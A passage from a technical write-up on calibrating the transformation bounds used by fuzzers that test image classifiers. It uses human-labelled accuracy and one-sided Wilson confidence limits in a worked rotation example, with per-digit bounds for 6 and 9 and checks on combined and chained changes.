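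The fuzzer could still be useful once somebody has measured the bounds, because it searches within them quickly and doesn't exceed them. Most of the speed gain comes from processing many images at once, and separate steps for each pixel raised the number of wrong predictions by only 2 to 9% in the main comparison. However, its intervals apply to individual pixels, so it can't use a limit such as "at most 20 degrees of rotation".

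### A worked calibration for rotation

A tester can use human answers to set a rotation limit without measuring visual change, because the angle itself can serve as the scale. In a made-up example, people correctly read 99% of upright handwritten digits, and the tester treats this figure as exact. The tester permits a drop of 3 percentage points, so people must correctly read at least 96% of the rotated digits. The tester collects 200 answers at each angle.

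| Angle | Correct answers | Accuracy | Lower 95% limit, simple formula | Lower 95% limit, one-sided Wilson method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 degrees | 197 of 200 | 98.5% | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| 30 degrees | 194 of 200 | 97.0% | 94.6% | 94.3% |

The bound should be 20 degrees until there is more evidence, because that is the only angle whose lower limit is above 96%. The measured accuracy at 30 degrees is also above 96%, at 97%, but with only 200 answers the true accuracy could well be 95%. The lower limits take this uncertainty into account.

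The simple formula subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the measured accuracy *p̂*:

$$\hat{p}-1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

At 20 degrees the lower limit is 0.985 − 1.96 × 0.0086 = 0.968, or 96.8%. This formula is unreliable when accuracy is close to 100%, where the Wilson method works better. A one-sided limit is appropriate because the tester only needs to know whether accuracy is too low. With a two-sided Wilson interval, the lower limit at 20 degrees would be 95.7%, and that angle would fail as well.

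So 20 degrees passes only narrowly. The one-sided Wilson method requires at least 197 correct answers out of 200, and one more mistake would have ruled out 20 degrees. The tester should choose the method before collecting any answers, because a tester who has seen them may be tempted to pick the method that gives the wider bound.

More answers could justify a wider bound. If accuracy at 30 degrees stayed at 97%, about 1,040 answers would put its lower limit at 96%, which would take roughly 35 minutes at two seconds per answer. When evidence is limited, this rule is more sensible than a search for a significant drop, because a small experiment leads to a tighter bound.

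The 200 answers should come from 200 different digits. If five people each look at the same 40 digits, they will mostly agree, and their 200 answers will provide little more information than 40. Even a perfect score on 40 digits gives a lower limit of 94%, which is too low to pass.

Testing many angles creates another risk, because one of them may pass by luck. The tester can reduce this risk by starting with a small angle, increasing it gradually, and stopping at the first angle that fails. Confirming the final bound with new digits and new people would also help.

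### Separate limits for 6 and 9

An average over all ten digits can hide low accuracy on two of them. Suppose the 200 digits at 30 degrees include 20 of each kind, and all six mistakes are on 6s and 9s. The overall accuracy is 97%, but people read the 6s and 9s correctly only 34 times out of 40, or 85% of the time.

A single rotation bound for all digits must be tight enough to keep a 6 from becoming a 9, which makes it unnecessarily tight for other digits. A 0 or an 8 looks much the same after half a turn, so its label may stay correct under any rotation. With a separate bound for each digit, the tool could rotate 0s and 8s much further. Every seed image has a label, which the tool can use to choose the bound.

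Setting a separate limit for each digit requires more answers. Twenty answers per digit are far too few for an angle to pass, even if all of them are correct. With 200 per digit, the tester needs 2,000 answers for each angle, which takes a little over an hour at two seconds per answer. Testing the risky digits separately and grouping the others may be enough.

Classes of photographs differ in similar ways. A football looks almost the same at any angle, while an arrow on a road sign can change meaning after a quarter turn. Measuring each class separately is hardly practical for a model with 1,000 classes, so the tester would have to look for pairs of classes that are likely to be confused.

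### Limits for combined changes

Limits that people have confirmed for one transformation at a time may be too loose when transformations are combined. If a rotation, a blur and a loss of contrast each leave 97% of images recognizable, and their effects are independent, all three together leave 0.97³, or about 91%. The actual share could be lower because changes can reinforce one another. For example, blur may narrow the opening at the top of a 4, and lower contrast may then hide it.

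One solution is to test the strongest permitted combinations. Four transformation parameters, each with a lower and an upper limit, give 2⁴ = 16 combinations of extremes. At 200 answers per combination, the test needs 3,200 answers. If people can still read the digits in all 16, weaker combinations are probably safe too, as long as the digits get steadily harder to read as each change gets stronger.

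For tools that chain random changes, it's simpler to have people label the mutants the tool makes. A tester could run DeepHunter, sample 200 mutants after 5 changes, 200 after 10 and 200 after 20, and calculate the lower limit for each chain length. If chains of 10 pass and chains of 20 don't, the tool should stop at 10 or use smaller changes. These samples would also include the unusual patterns that coverage guidance tends to build up, such as the dotted frame around the 3, which an experiment with single changes would never show.
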